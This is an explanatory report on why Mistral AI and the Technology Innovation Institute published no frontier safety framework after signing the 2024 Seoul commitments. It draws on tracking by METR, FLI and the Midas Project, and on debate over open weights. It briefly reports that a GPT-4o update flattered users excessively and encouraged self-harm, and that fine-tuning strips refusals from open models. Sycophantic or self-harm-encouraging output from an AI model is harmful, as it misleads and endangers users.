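# Why Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute published no frontier safety framework by the February 2025 Paris summit

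## What the Seoul signatories promised to publish

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary pledges that sixteen AI developers made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each signatory undertook to publish a frontier safety framework explaining which severe risks it tests its models for, what level of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model comes near that level. The frameworks were due by the next summit, the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. Mistral AI of France and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) of Abu Dhabi, both known for models that anyone can download, signed the pledges but had published no framework when the Paris summit opened. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list kept by METR, a non-profit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous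 capabilities, includes both among the signatories without one. How much of a breach this was depends on the wording of the pledges, which set a firm date but are much less precise about which developers count as being at the frontier.

### The two organisations

Mistral AI is a private company in Paris, founded by Arthur Mensch, who came from Google's DeepMind, and two former Meta researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Its company history, *Putting frontier AI in everyone's hands*, dates its founding to April 2023 and the hiring of its hundredth employee to 30 September 2024, so it had fewer than a hundred staff when it signed in Seoul. It has grown quickly since. According to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026), investors put in €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, and the company sells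 itself to European industry and governments as an alternative to American suppliers.

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is part of the Advanced Technology Research Council, the Abu Dhabi government body that oversees technology research in the emirate. It opened in 2020, and besides its work on AI it runs research centres in fields such as quantum computing, cryptography and robotics. In AI it is best known for Falcon, a family of large language models.

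Both organisations release open weights. A language model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, has about seven billion. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers, where users send in text and get text back, and the developer can filter requests, change the model or cut off a customer. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and train it further. Mistral presented this as a selling point in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), the statement that accompanied Mistral 7B, saying that developers with the weights could "customise the guardrails" instead of depending on the choices of a closed provider. People in the industry often call such models "open source", though strictly that term requires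 more than the weights.

Neither organisation hid this approach from the governments in Seoul. The UK government's press release announcing the pledges, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), includes a statement by TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, that the institute was "committed to open source its large language models". Mistral, by contrast, had promised from the start to sell proprietary models alongside its open ones, and in February 2024 it did not release the weights of Mistral Large, then its flagship.

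### The text of the commitments

The quotation here comes from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the official document. The opening paragraph contains the main promise. The signatories undertake to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, and to show how they have done so by "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France. The British government interpreted the promise the same way on the day of the announcement, saying that companies that had not already published frameworks would each do so, and would release their thresholds before the French summit.

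The Seoul document first lists general good practices, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) and reporting what models can and cannot do, and then sets out eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

Five of the eight commitments fall under the first outcome, that organisations identify, assess and manage risks effectively. Under commitment I, signatories assess the risks of a frontier model across its life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Under commitment II, the centre of the document, they set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close a model is to crossing one. They may define a threshold by the model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or where the model is used,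 so long as someone could tell whether a model had breached it. Under commitment III, they say how they will keep risks within the thresholds, and under commitment IV, what they will do if a model reaches one. In the extreme, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk within the thresholds. Under commitment V, they promise to keep improving at all of this.

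The second outcome, accountability, has only commitment VI, in which signatories promise to keep the first five and to assign the roles and resources for doing so. The third outcome, transparency, includes commitments VII and VIII. Commitment VII covers what signatories tell the public about their implementation. Under commitment VIII, they explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks.

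The document does not define "severe risks", but a separate ministerial statement from the same summit gave some guidance. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, lists the ministers' examples as helping malicious actors to acquire chemical or biological weapons, and an AI system's ability to evade human oversight. France and the United Arab Emirates, the home countries of Mistral and TII, both joined that statement, which aimed to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit. So the governments that the two organisations would naturally have consulted were working on a similar task to the same deadline.

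Four organisations joined the list of signatories shortly before the deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government's official page for the pledges, records an update on 7 February 2025 that added organisations, and the regulatory news service MLex (2025) named the four that day. This report takes the home countries of the original sixteen signatories from TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

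| Home country | Signed in May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.ai, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

### How a framework works

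Frontier safety frameworks existed before Seoul. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, since updated). The dangers these policies most often cover are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

An invented example shows the mechanism. Suppose a developer fixes this threshold: a model must not enable people with an undergraduate science degree, and no specialist training, to plan the production of a known biological weapon. To test for it, the developer recruits forty such graduates before each release. Twenty work on a planning exercise with the model, in a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and twenty work with a web search alone. Specialists mark the plans out of 100. The framework says that if the first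 group averages 20 points more than the second, the developer will treat the model as having reached the threshold. (It tests the version without refusals because a user may find a way around them, and the aim is to learn what the model is capable of.)

The first model gives a gap of 6 points, and the developer releases it. Its successor gives a gap of 27, which triggers the framework's safeguard: a filter that blocks dangerous biological requests, together with tighter security around the weights. The framework also says that an outside team must fail to defeat the filter within two weeks, but the team defeats it in three days. The last part of the framework, which the developer made public in advance, rules out releasing the model without a working safeguard. The developer can repair the filter and try again, or retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge.

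Real frameworks have the same parts, usually with less precise numbers or none. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR excerpts, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. OpenAI's framework rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the next level up it also requires safeguards during development. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi like TII, monitors for two hazards, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity.

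Not every published framework goes so far. Of the twelve that METR compared in the December 2025 edition, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and METR still counts it as a published policy. This suggests that Mistral or TII could have got onto METR's list with a fairly modest document. A small staff is therefore a weaker excuse for publishing nothing than it first appears, although a framework backed by serious tests would have taken much more work.

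### Exemptions, secrecy and changes of plan

The commitments contain no exemption for developers that release open weights. They mention weights twice, both times in connection with security. Signatories are to protect "proprietary and unreleased" weights from theft, and to describe "robust security controls for unreleased model weights" among their mitigations. The word "unreleased" allows for developers that publish their weights, since weights that are free to download need no protection from theft. The other duties apply to open developers as well, so they still have to assess a frontier model before deployment, set risk thresholds, and hold the model back if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds.

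The commitments contain no named exemption for less capable developers either, but their definition of frontier AI could support one. The signatories define frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that can do a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Every reference to models or systems in the commitments pertains to frontier AI only. Read strictly, this covers very few models at any one time, and a signatory whose best model trails the leaders could say that it has nothing to assess.

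That reading is hard to reconcile with the opening paragraph, which names each organisation and has all of them promise a framework by a set date. It makes no exception for a signatory that has no frontier model on that date. A framework is in any case mostly a plan for future models, so a developer some way behind the frontier could still publish one that says which capabilities would trigger its safeguards. METR has drafted roughly this kind of example, an "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI", and a later version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* links to it. The scope sentence more naturally reads as limiting which models a framework must cover, while leaving the duty to publish one intact, though the drafters could have made this clearer.

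Commitment VII lets signatories withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share fuller details with trusted actors, including their home governments, where appropriate. Those governments are the United Arab Emirates for TII, which is owned by the government of one of the emirates, and France for Mistral, which also hosted the summit by which the frameworks were due. Either signatory could therefore have shared safety plans privately without the public knowing. But the exception concerns details of implementation. It would justify leaving some of them out of a published framework, but it is hard to use it to justify publishing no framework at all.

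The signatories also said, according to AGORA's copy, that their approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve in the future" because the science was still developing, and that they would be open about any change, "including their reasons, through public updates". A company that had decided to manage severe risks by some route other than a published framework would have changed its approach in this sense, and would have owed the public an explanation. It would therefore be a weak defence to argue that the sentence covers only how a company manages risk, and not a missed publication date.

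### No penalty and no inspector

All of this is voluntary. The commitments attach no penalty to a missed deadline, and they name no body to check who has met it. Governments appear as advisers on thresholds and as recipients of confidential information. Commitment VIII, the nearest thing to a provision for outside checking, leaves each signatory free to report that no outsider is involved. (The legal duties that the European Union has since placed on some developers come from a separate law, the AI Act.)

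For this reason, several people quoted in the British government's announcement treated the pledges as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them and said that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough for safety. The scheme's only enforcement was that outsiders would read the frameworks and criticise the bad ones. If a signatory publishes nothing, outsiders can only point out that its framework is missing.

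There was already reason to doubt that voluntary promises would hold. At the previous summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, given that record, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

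## The missed deadline and the response to it

Of the sixteen organisations that signed in Seoul, ten had published a frontier safety framework by about the time of the Paris summit. Mistral and TII were among the six that had not. These figures come from METR's list as it stood in early 2025, which covers all twenty signatories, including the four that joined shortly before the deadline. It shows eleven frameworks and nothing from seven signatories. The remaining two had published documents of a different kind. IBM's summarised its existing AI governance practices but was not a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's was a framework for AI that runs on devices.

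| Early 2025 | Signed in May 2024 | Added by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (a draft) | Magic |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia |

Nationality explains little of this pattern, since companies from South Korea, Canada and Abu Dhabi all published frameworks. A framework also didn't have to be finished to count, since METR included xAI's draft.

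METR is also unlikely to have overlooked a framework. Its staff had noticed the IBM and Samsung documents and explained how each differed from what the signatories had promised, so they would probably have noted a comparable document from Mistral or TII. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024), part of the licence for its Falcon 3 models, is about as close as TII came. It forbids users to break the law, exploit or harm minors or other living beings, spread verifiably false information in order to harm others, or defame or harass people. These rules apply to users, and the policy does not commit TII to testing its models for dangerous capabilities or to holding a model back if the tests go badly.

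### After the deadline

In March 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. The new one was almost certainly Nvidia's, since Nvidia is the only company on METR's later list of twelve that is missing from the earlier list of eleven. Nvidia had signed the commitments only days before the Paris summit, so it seems to have published within weeks of signing, whereas Mistral and TII had had almost nine months by the summit.

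METR's December 2025 comparison still listed twelve companies with published frameworks, which leaves eight of the twenty signatories without one: Mistral, TII, Inflection AI, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax, IBM and Samsung. Several of the twelve had revised their frameworks in the meantime. Google DeepMind was on version 3.0, and xAI no longer called its framework a draft.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies on safety twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July with evidence up to 3 June, lists Mistral as having signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework. By 3 June, Mistral was almost sixteen months late. The index lists Zhipu, under its newer name Z.ai, the same way.

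FLI does not grade TII, so METR's December 2025 list is the most recent dated outside check on the institute. TII could have published a framework in 2026 that neither organisation has recorded, although there is no sign that it has.

Mistral passed up a second opportunity to describe its safety work in public. A voluntary reporting scheme under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process started in February 2025. Developers answer a questionnaire on subjects such as risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each submitted a substantive report by June 2026, but Mistral, Meta and xAI had not. A report would not have fulfilled the Seoul promise to publish a framework with thresholds, but it would have given outsiders something to read and taken Mistral less work than a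 framework backed by new tests.

### The Midas Project's grades

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, went further than METR and graded the original sixteen signatories on how well they had kept the commitment. It published the results on a website called the Seoul Commitment Tracker. In a press release of 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. Six organisations received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-.

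*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists six signatories as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. The ten that had not fully met them did not all fail in the same way, since Meta and xAI had both published something.

The press release does not name the recipients of the six Fs, but METR lists exactly six original signatories without a framework for severe risks: Mistral, TII, Inflection AI, Zhipu, IBM and Samsung. If the Midas Project gave its lowest grade to signatories without such a framework, as seems most natural, then Mistral and TII both received an F. This is an inference from matching totals, and it is weaker for TII, which the press release never mentions.

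A company could get full marks for compliance without having a good framework. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, and the best grade it gave was mediocre. So the gap between the signatories that published frameworks and those that did not was smaller than a simple list suggests. But critics can quote even a vague threshold back to a company when it releases its next model.

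Jimmy Pham, who managed the programme at the Midas Project, said that governments and civil society should stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without following through. There is some evidence that Mistral and TII did gain such benefits. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a May 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was lukewarm about the pledges overall but welcomed the participation of Mistral, TII and a Chinese company because it seemed good for international governance. The post also criticised people for paying almost no attention to what companies' safety documents contained or whether companies followed them, and for mostly sorting developers into those with safety plans and those without. By that test, Mistral and TII gained some credit by signing in May 2024 and should have lost it in February 2025, when they had still published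 no framework.

### What the governments did in Paris

The frameworks were due on the day the Paris summit opened, and the summit was the obvious place for governments to ask about the missing ones. But according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the London defence think tank RUSI, the French organisers' programme excluded any follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks in Seoul.

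Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, recalls that one purpose of the summit series had been to give leading companies a place to present and improve their frameworks. In Paris, the participating organisations had to arrange those presentations themselves, hastily, in hotels around the city. Laura Caroli writes in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that many of the Seoul signatories had complied, but that none of them presented a framework at the summit itself and they used the stage to talk about innovation and show off new products.

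Nobody presented a framework on the main stage, which suited the signatories that had none because nothing there drew attention to the lack. eTrade for all, in a commentary favourable to the French approach, mentions that France celebrated Mistral's success at the summit as its flagship developer of open models.

An early draft of the governments' joint statement, seen by MLex, contained a commitment to "clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary pledges from the earlier summits. Monitoring could have mattered a good deal, because the Seoul commitments name no body to check whether anyone has kept them. Somebody in government would have had to draw up a list like METR's, and Mistral and TII would have been on it. The final text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, commends the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but on the pledges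 it says only that "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

In diplomatic language, this is very weak support. eTrade for all describes the verb as "just short of ignoring" and far from endorsing or encouraging. That commentary welcomed the turn away from long-term risks, while Campos, Touzet and Ó hÉigeartaigh all regretted it. Their agreement about what happened, despite this difference, is fairly good evidence that the organisers pushed the Seoul pledges aside.

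The missed deadline was awkward for France, because Mistral was the only French signatory and the deadline had been set for the French summit. But the organisers gave little prominence to severe risk in general. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes an opening address that dismissed existential risk as science fiction, and says that the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park, was discussed in a back room. He also cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted on leaving existential risk out of the summit statement. France wanted a summit about investment, and announced €109 billion of it. That aim is enough to explain the programme, though a wish to protect Mistral would have led to the same choices.

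Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the statement. Britain, which had collected the pledges together with South Korea, refused. A British spokesperson quoted by CSIS complained that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions of national security. The complaint came from the side that wanted more on safety, but it did not concern the missing frameworks. South Korea has since courted Mistral as a partner. In Digital Today's *National AI Strategy Committee discusses South Korea France AI cooperation with Mistral*, the Korean side describes the company's philosophy of efficiency and openness as fully aligned with the national AI strategy. British or Korean officials may have asked Mistral and TII about their frameworks in private, but if so, neither organization published a document in response.

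Much of the press criticism was about the summit rather than individual signatories. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that Paris was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely". A comment article in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that the governments should have made the voluntary commitments mandatory, so that companies had to run safety tests before releasing a new system and share the results. According to MLex's *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (2025), speakers at a session on the summit's first day also called the results of voluntary risk reporting patchy and suggested that legislation might be necessary.

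India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026. Mistral had still published no framework when FLI stopped collecting evidence that June.

### Last place in the 2026 safety ranking

Mistral's omission became more widely known in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI) graded the company for the first time. FLI gave it an F, with a score of 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 4.3, and ranked it last of nine companies.

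FLI calculated the score by averaging reviewers' grades in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators across these areas and gave it to seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and decided how to weigh the indicators within each area. FLI averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. Mistral received an F in five areas and a D- in information sharing. An F covers every average below 0.7, so a company with five Fs can still score slightly above zero overall.

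| Company | Overall score | Signed in Seoul | Framework published | Answered FLI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | No | No | No |
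| Mistral | 0.33 | Yes | No | No |

The missing framework accounts for only part of Mistral's result. xAI has a framework and received a D for it, which is worth at least 1.0 and less than 1.3. Had Mistral earned the same in that area and nothing more elsewhere, its overall score would have been between 0.4 and 0.55, still an F and still below xAI. Mistral also did badly on tests of how safely its models behave, and the reviewers found little evidence that it had engaged with the most extreme risks. FLI says that the company's leaders play these risks down, which is relevant to why it might not have wanted a framework. The signature in Seoul still helped slightly, since FLI notes that companies without frameworks gained something in the framework area for having signed relevant safety commitments, although one reviewer dismissed this as generic.

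Mistral's last place among the nine companies FLI graded does not mean it is last in the industry, because FLI left out many weaker or more obscure developers, including TII and the signatories Inflection AI and MiniMax. FLI chose companies mainly for the strength of their models, using a public leaderboard from April 2026, and for their continued investment in new ones. It also requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was the only European company on the list and may have been included because of that rule.

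The exact score warrants caution for other reasons too. FLI relies mostly on public documents, and admits that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. To help fill the gap, it emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026, but Mistral did not reply. A developer that tested carefully without disclosing it would score badly on this method. The reviewers' own views also matter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that FLI has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers have significant concerns about advanced AI.

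These limits affect the grade much more than the finding that the framework is missing. The Seoul signatories promised to publish, and whether a company has done so can be checked in public documents. The finding does not depend on sharing the reviewers' fears about superintelligence.

A published framework was also becoming a weaker guarantee. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, in some cases making restraint depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The public can see these retreats by comparing versions, because the four companies had put their earlier policies in writing. That weakens one possible defence of Mistral, that it had at least not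 made detailed promises and then withdrawn them.

### Mistral's reply and TII's silence

Neither Mistral nor TII is known to have given any public reason in early 2025 for missing the deadline. The Seoul text said signatories would explain changes of approach through public updates, and there is no record of such an update from either.

Mistral responded to the FLI ranking seventeen months after the deadline. It told the French news agency AFP that FLI had designed its criteria for closed models, whose makers share nothing about their code or training, and that the ranking "penalises" open-weight ones. Mistral argued that businesses using an open-weight model decide how to adjust and deploy it, and can build the safety controls they need. AFP added that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which all ranked above Mistral, also publish many open-weight models.

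Mistral responded to the criticism in a statement to Axios. It said that letting a few companies decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else was also a risk, and that open models, which independent researchers can examine, were the check on that concentration of power. This is a real argument about who should control AI, but it does not seem to count against publishing a framework, which also lets outsiders see how a company decides what is safe.

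Mistral's other answer to AFP was short: "we comply" with the European AI Act. Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs FLI, was not impressed. Europe had traditionally led on AI safety because of its work on that law, he told the agency, and he had really expected Mistral to have done more. He said that FLI had contacted the company many times and that Mistral had decided not even to answer the questionnaire, unlike most of the companies. (Five of the nine did answer, so "most" is accurate, if only just.)

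Both of Mistral's answers responded to a poor grade. As AFP and Axios report them, they do not mention the Seoul commitments or explain why the framework never appeared. Mistral also does not claim in them to have a framework that FLI missed, which would have been the simplest rebuttal if it were true. The people who cite open weights or the AI Act as reasons for the omission are mostly outside the company. Mistral has used both points to defend its safety record in general, and a reader can reasonably suppose that the same thinking lay behind its decision in 2025, but the company has not said so.

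TII has made no known statement, in early 2025 or since, about why it did not publish a framework or whether it still intends to. FLI did not grade it, so journalists covering the ranking had no reason to ask it for comment, and the Midas Project's press release singled out other companies.

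## Open release as a reason

When AFP asked Mistral about its last place in the 2026 ranking, the company answered that the criteria penalise open-weight models. Applied to the missing framework, the argument would be that the first frontier safety frameworks came from companies that keep their models on their own servers, and that a developer that releases its weights cannot keep many of the promises in them. That is largely true, but such a developer still decides whether to release each model's weights, and a threshold would give it a rule for making that decision.

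### What a developer gives up

A developer can publish safety filters along with a model's weights, but anyone running the model privately can switch them off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Training the model to refuse dangerous requests gives only a little more protection, because users can fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose) until it stops refusing. Casper and colleagues report that people have already done this to thousands of open-weight text models. They think enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so the most a developer can do is make this take more work.

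The developer also loses the ability to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released that August, which users have since downloaded about three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing the model, but existing copies would still work.

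Publishing the weights also makes monitoring much harder, because the developer can no longer check who its customers are or look for suspicious requests, and it often doesn't know how people have modified the model.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the developer's second model improved graduates' plans for a biological weapon by 27 points. If the developer planned to publish the weights, its filter and tighter security would not help, because users could remove the filter and nobody would need to steal the weights. It would have to retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge or keep the weights private.

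The same lack of central control makes open weights useful. Independent researchers were able to study the safety of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model close to the frontier when it appeared, because they could download it. Casper and colleagues count such research among the benefits of open weights, along with a wider distribution of power over AI. They survey ways to make open release safer and do not argue for stopping it.

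### Two conclusions from the same facts

Mistral concludes that safety controls are mainly the responsibility of whoever deploys the model. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) states that technology "should be as neutral as possible" and that the company trusts users to choose controls suited to their own priorities. *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, an entry in ConductAtlas' database tracking companies' terms, summarises the 2026 model card for Mistral Medium 3.5 as making organisations that deploy the open weights primarily responsible for safety measures in their own setting. ConductAtlas marks its summary as partly inferred, so it is weaker evidence than the usage policy or the reply to AFP. All three sources date from well after the Paris summit, so they only suggest what Mistral thought in February 2025.

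For ordinary harms, leaving safeguards to the customers who deploy a model is sensible. A hospital that builds a system to answer patients' questions knows far more than Mistral about which answers could hurt patients. A bank knows which financial advice it may lawfully give. Mistral cannot anticipate every such use, and a single set of filters would be too strict for some customers and too loose for others.

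The division works much less well for the severe risks that the Seoul commitments address. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is also a deployer, and he won't install controls that would stop him. The hospital's precautions don't affect his copy of the model. Other deployers can't protect the public by testing the model carefully either, because he can get it as soon as they can.

This leads to the opposite conclusion, that thresholds set in advance matter more for open models because the developer has one chance to get the decision right. OpenAI applied the idea when it released gpt-oss. It accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model. Casper and colleagues likewise want developers to test deliberately modified versions, and to release models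 in stages so that unexpected problems appear before the weights are public.

The second conclusion is much stronger for severe risks. Mistral still has a point, since a framework copied from Anthropic or OpenAI would suit an open developer badly. Such a developer would have to leave out most of the promises about monitoring and account bans, and say much more about tests before release. But Mistral and TII were free to write such a framework under the Seoul text.

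### What Mistral and TII published instead

Mistral's usage policy is the closest it has to a public statement of what people may not do with its models. The version in force from 28 November 2025 bars illegal activity, child sexual abuse material, hate, fraud, misinformation and several other kinds of content. The closest it comes to addressing severe risks is a line on activities with a high risk of physical harm, such as weapons development, warfare and the operation of critical infrastructure. It does not name biological or chemical weapons, or mention that a model might escape human control. By June 2026 Mistral had added a ban on creating malware, exploiting vulnerabilities and bypassing safety filters, according to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy*.

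Mistral can enforce these rules by suspending or closing an account and, where appropriate, reporting the user to the authorities. This works for its chatbot, Le Chat, and for models that developers reach through its platform. However, Mistral states that the policy does not apply to its open-source models or to products running on the infrastructure of customers or partners. Customers who host its products themselves have separate contracts, and Mistral makes them agree to follow the usage policy for models that generate audio. Someone who only downloads an open model has signed no such contract.

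Mistral released Mistral Large 3, its December 2025 flagship, under Apache 2.0, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. This standard software licence sets conditions on matters such as copyright notices and patents, but doesn't limit what people use the software for. Anyone who downloads the model must still obey the law, but makes no promise to Mistral about dangerous uses.

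TII imposes more on its users. TII's *Terms and Conditions* (2024), the licence for the Falcon 2 model, is based on Apache 2.0 but adds an acceptable-use policy. Users must follow the policy, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must include the same restrictions as enforceable terms in their own agreement, so that they also bind later recipients. TII can change the policy later, and users must check its website for the current version.

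So a person who downloads Falcon has legally promised more than a person who downloads Mistral Large 3, but in practice the promise does little to prevent severe misuse. The licence is perpetual and irrevocable, though subject to its terms, and TII has no technical means of seeing what happens on a private computer. The Falcon 2 version of the policy, from May 2024, contains four general prohibitions and names no severe risk. Making a biological weapon would break at least two of them, because it is illegal and harms living beings. TII used the same four prohibitions for Falcon 3 that December, seven months after it had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks, although it could easily have added a line about weapons or cyberattacks.

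Mistral also offers a moderation service that sorts text into categories such as hate, violence and self-harm so that deployers can block it. This suits a company that wants a well-behaved chatbot, but as with any external filter, a user who has the weights can run the model without it. Model cards, the technical descriptions that accompany a release, can include safety test results and list deployers' responsibilities, but they describe a model that the developer has already decided to release.

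Like TII's policy, Mistral's documents place duties on users and do not commit the developer to holding a model back after a bad test result.

The usage policy also shows a limit of the open-weights argument. Mistral has all the usual controls over its hosted models, which included the first Mistral Large. The openness of its other models did not prevent it from writing a framework for the hosted ones, though such a framework would have been incomplete.

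### Open release among the twenty signatories

If open release were a good explanation, most signatories that release weights should have published no framework, and most of the others should have published one. The last column of this table follows METR's list. That list does not record who releases weights, so the middle column names a well-known general-purpose language model for each signatory, based on general knowledge of the industry.

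| Signatory | Open-weight language model by February 2025 | Framework by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Command R+ | Yes |
| G42 | Jais | Yes |
| Google | Gemma | Yes |
| Meta | Llama | Yes |
| Microsoft | Phi-3 | Yes |
| xAI | Grok-1 | Yes (draft) |
| 01.AI | Yi-34B | No |
| IBM | Granite | No (another document) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-Text-01 | No |
| Mistral AI | Mistral 7B | No |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B | No (probably by March) |
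| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon | No |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-4-9B | No |
| Amazon | None of its main models | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | Yes |
| Magic | None known | Yes |
| Naver | None known | Yes |
| OpenAI | None since GPT-2 in 2019 | Yes |
| Inflection AI | None known | No |
| Samsung Electronics | None known | No (another document) |

Six of the thirteen open developers had published a framework, compared with five of the seven others. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is fragile with so few companies. Nvidia's framework followed within weeks, which would bring the open group to seven of thirteen. The three Chinese signatories, which all release weights and had not published, account for most of the remaining gap. Without them, the figures by March are seven of ten open developers and five of seven others, which is practically the same rate.

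Some open developers, such as Google, are poor comparisons for Mistral and TII. Google published the weights of its Gemma models, but Fortune (2026) counts it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that generally keep their most advanced models closed. Google's framework could therefore rely on the usual controls for the models that mattered most. Cohere and G42 are closer comparisons. Cohere let anyone download Command R+, then its most capable model, for non-commercial use, and G42 has released its Jais models for Arabic and English. Both are much smaller AI developers than Google or Meta, and both had a framework by the Paris summit.

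### Meta's framework

Meta is the main counterexample because open release was central to its AI strategy in early 2025, yet it published its framework on 3 February, a week before the summit. It had been publishing Llama models since February 2023, and its leaders campaigned for openness at least as loudly as Mistral's. Meta's announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), links the framework to the promise made in Seoul and calls open-source AI "essential" to American leadership in technology.

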